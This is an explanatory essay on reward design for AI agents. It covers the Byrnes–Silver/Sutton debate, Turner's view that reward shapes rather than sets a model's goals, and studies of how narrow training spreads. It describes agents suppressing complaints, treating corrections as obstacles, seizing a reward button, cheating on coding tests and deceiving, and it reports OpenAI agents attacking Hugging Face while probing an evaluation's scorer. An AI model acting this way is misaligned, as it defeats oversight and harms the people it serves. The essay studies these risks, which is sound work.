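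### Adjusting the reward as people complain

Silver and Sutton welcome strategies that people would not have thought of. Steven Byrnes pointed out in 2025 that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind had just published a paper treating such strategies as a hazard. Byrnes agrees with both groups, because he thinks long plans that nobody anticipated make an agent both more capable and more dangerous. He also agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents learning mainly from experience will eventually surpass people, but he objects that neither they nor anyone else knows what reward would make such an agent care about people.

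Silver and Sutton answer that users would keep adjusting the reward. In a podcast, Silver discussed the story of an AI system that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He said that a system whose overall aim was human well-being would detect people's distress when it began making too many paperclips, and would change its combination of measurements. He added that making this safe would require a great deal of research.

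Byrnes replies that user feedback only chooses which combination of measurements to reward, which does not help if a powerful optimiser would do harm with any of them. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could get its best result by forcing the user into a life of exercise. If people's complaints lowered its reward, it would have a reason to prevent the complaints, but not necessarily to fix what caused them. Byrnes grants that developers can correct rewards after the fact for now. For example, when the boat in CoastRunners circles a lagoon for points, they can add rewards for passing markers along the course. But he expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat a correction as an obstacle to overcome.

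His argument depends heavily on the assumption that every proposed combination is dangerous. He supports it with examples, and Silver and Sutton do not propose one that would be safe for an agent of unlimited ability. Their case is stronger for agents that people can still interrupt, because the user's complaints then arrive in time to change what the agent does.

Byrnes also argues that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream can learn that he wants ice cream and that queueing is how to get it. But learning this gives the agent no reason to respect the queue. He suggests that people usually respect queues because human brains reward fitting in with others, and nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent reward.

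Byrnes is less worried about today's chatbots, mainly because of pretraining rather than because people judge their responses. Pretraining makes a language model imitate human text, so he thinks we can largely take its apparent kindness at face value, with some caveats. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right, much of RLHF's apparent safety comes from the starting model and the penalty for moving away from it, so replacing measured rewards with judged responses would not protect an agent trained from scratch in the same way.

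Byrnes doesn't accept MONA as the answer either. Limiting the reward to a short time horizon would reduce a system's incentive to plan against people, but he thinks very capable systems will probably need long-term goals, and that the restriction gives up too much. He believes a safe reward function probably exists and is looking for one by studying human social instincts.

### From a reward to a model's aims

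A further argument, if sound, would make the safeguard stronger than its proponents claim. Its premises are that the reward in RLHF depends only on text and that training makes a model pursue its reward. The conclusion is that the model will pursue only certain kinds of text, so it will have no aims about the world beyond the conversation and no reason to deceive anyone or resist correction. Atlas Wang uses similar reasoning to claim that such models cannot plan or deceive in pursuit of hidden goals.

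Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes the second step. He holds that reward shapes a policy without becoming the policy's goal. The algorithm REINFORCE, published in 1992 and closely related to PPO, shows what he means. After each response, it changes the policy's weights by

change in weights = α · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where α is the learning rate and the last term is the direction that makes response y more likely. The reward is only a multiplier. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, in the same direction, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent the reward or to seek it.

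Turner's point is usually a reason for optimism, since he uses it against the fear that a trained system will seize control of its own reward. But it also means that scoring only text doesn't guarantee a model will aim only at producing text of a certain kind. Two models might both recommend the number 12 bus, one because its internal computation favours whatever gets the visitor to the museum, and the other because its computation favours whatever sounds confident. Their identical answers get the same score, so that score cannot favour either model. What a model ends up aiming at, if it aims at anything, depends on which tendencies training strengthened, including those it already had from pretraining on text by people with many different aims.

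Participants in the 2024 debate about older warnings replied that some systems do optimise for reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book Turner had criticised, was describing agents that learn value functions, which AlphaGo uses to search for good moves. One participant cited DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, as a more recent step in that direction. Another largely agreed with Turner about policy-gradient methods but warned against assuming that their simple update could never produce a system that plans.

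The search argument does not support the inference about text either, because a planner evaluates its options with what it has learned. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug, even though it would be intensely rewarding, because they judge the plan by their current values. He also imagines an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The reward function reads only a signal from a wire behind the wall, but the agent will probably come to want the button pressed and may try to take control of it. Similarly, a text-only reward could lead a model to aim for something outside the text, such as pleasing the user, if that reliably coincided with high scores.

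Suppose, though, that a system only chose the response with the highest score, and that the raters had scored responses by their likely effects. The system would then choose responses for those predicted effects. It would send the visitor to the museum because the raters expected the visitor to get there. An outside observer could hardly distinguish this system from one that aimed to get the visitor to the museum, at least until the raters' forecasts turned out wrong.

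The first step of the argument is also out of date for many systems. Developers now train agents to use tools over many steps, with rewards that depend on whether code passes its tests or a database has changed as intended. These rewards include a term for the state of the world, though often a narrow one. An agent can also learn about the process that scores it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer. How training produces such motives is still unknown, and METR wants companies to investigate this after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

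### How far a lesson spreads

Training a model on one kind of text can change its behaviour far beyond that kind of text. In studies from 2025, models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to give harmful advice, behave deceptively and sabotage safety research. We would not expect this if training gave a model only narrow preferences about the kind of text it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) examines whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

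The OpenAI team had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, each designed to test one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The team then replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

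The most informative version used only conversations about health. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the resulting model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and it did better on 17. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, where a higher score meant less cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A general measure of misalignment improved from 0.840 to 0.877, but that difference could easily be chance.

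Rewarding text about medicine therefore changed what a model did with code. This suggests that a reward confined to text can teach a model something beyond that text. It also supports judging responses, since careful judgements in one field improved behaviour in others. But the coding score was still only 0.400, so the model kept much of its tendency to cheat. OpenAI was also testing its own method, partly on its own internal evaluations, and the paper does not establish which part of the training produced the effect.

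A judge can also learn broad tendencies from narrow data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that narrow training made a reward model prefer misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated, open-ended questions. Language models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs of responses showed much less of this effect on the corresponding measure. The comparison is rough because the study scored reward models by which response they ranked higher and language models by which one they found more probable. If the result holds up, a developer who relies on a judge instead of outcomes has to examine what the judge learned from its training data, including about subjects the data didn't cover.
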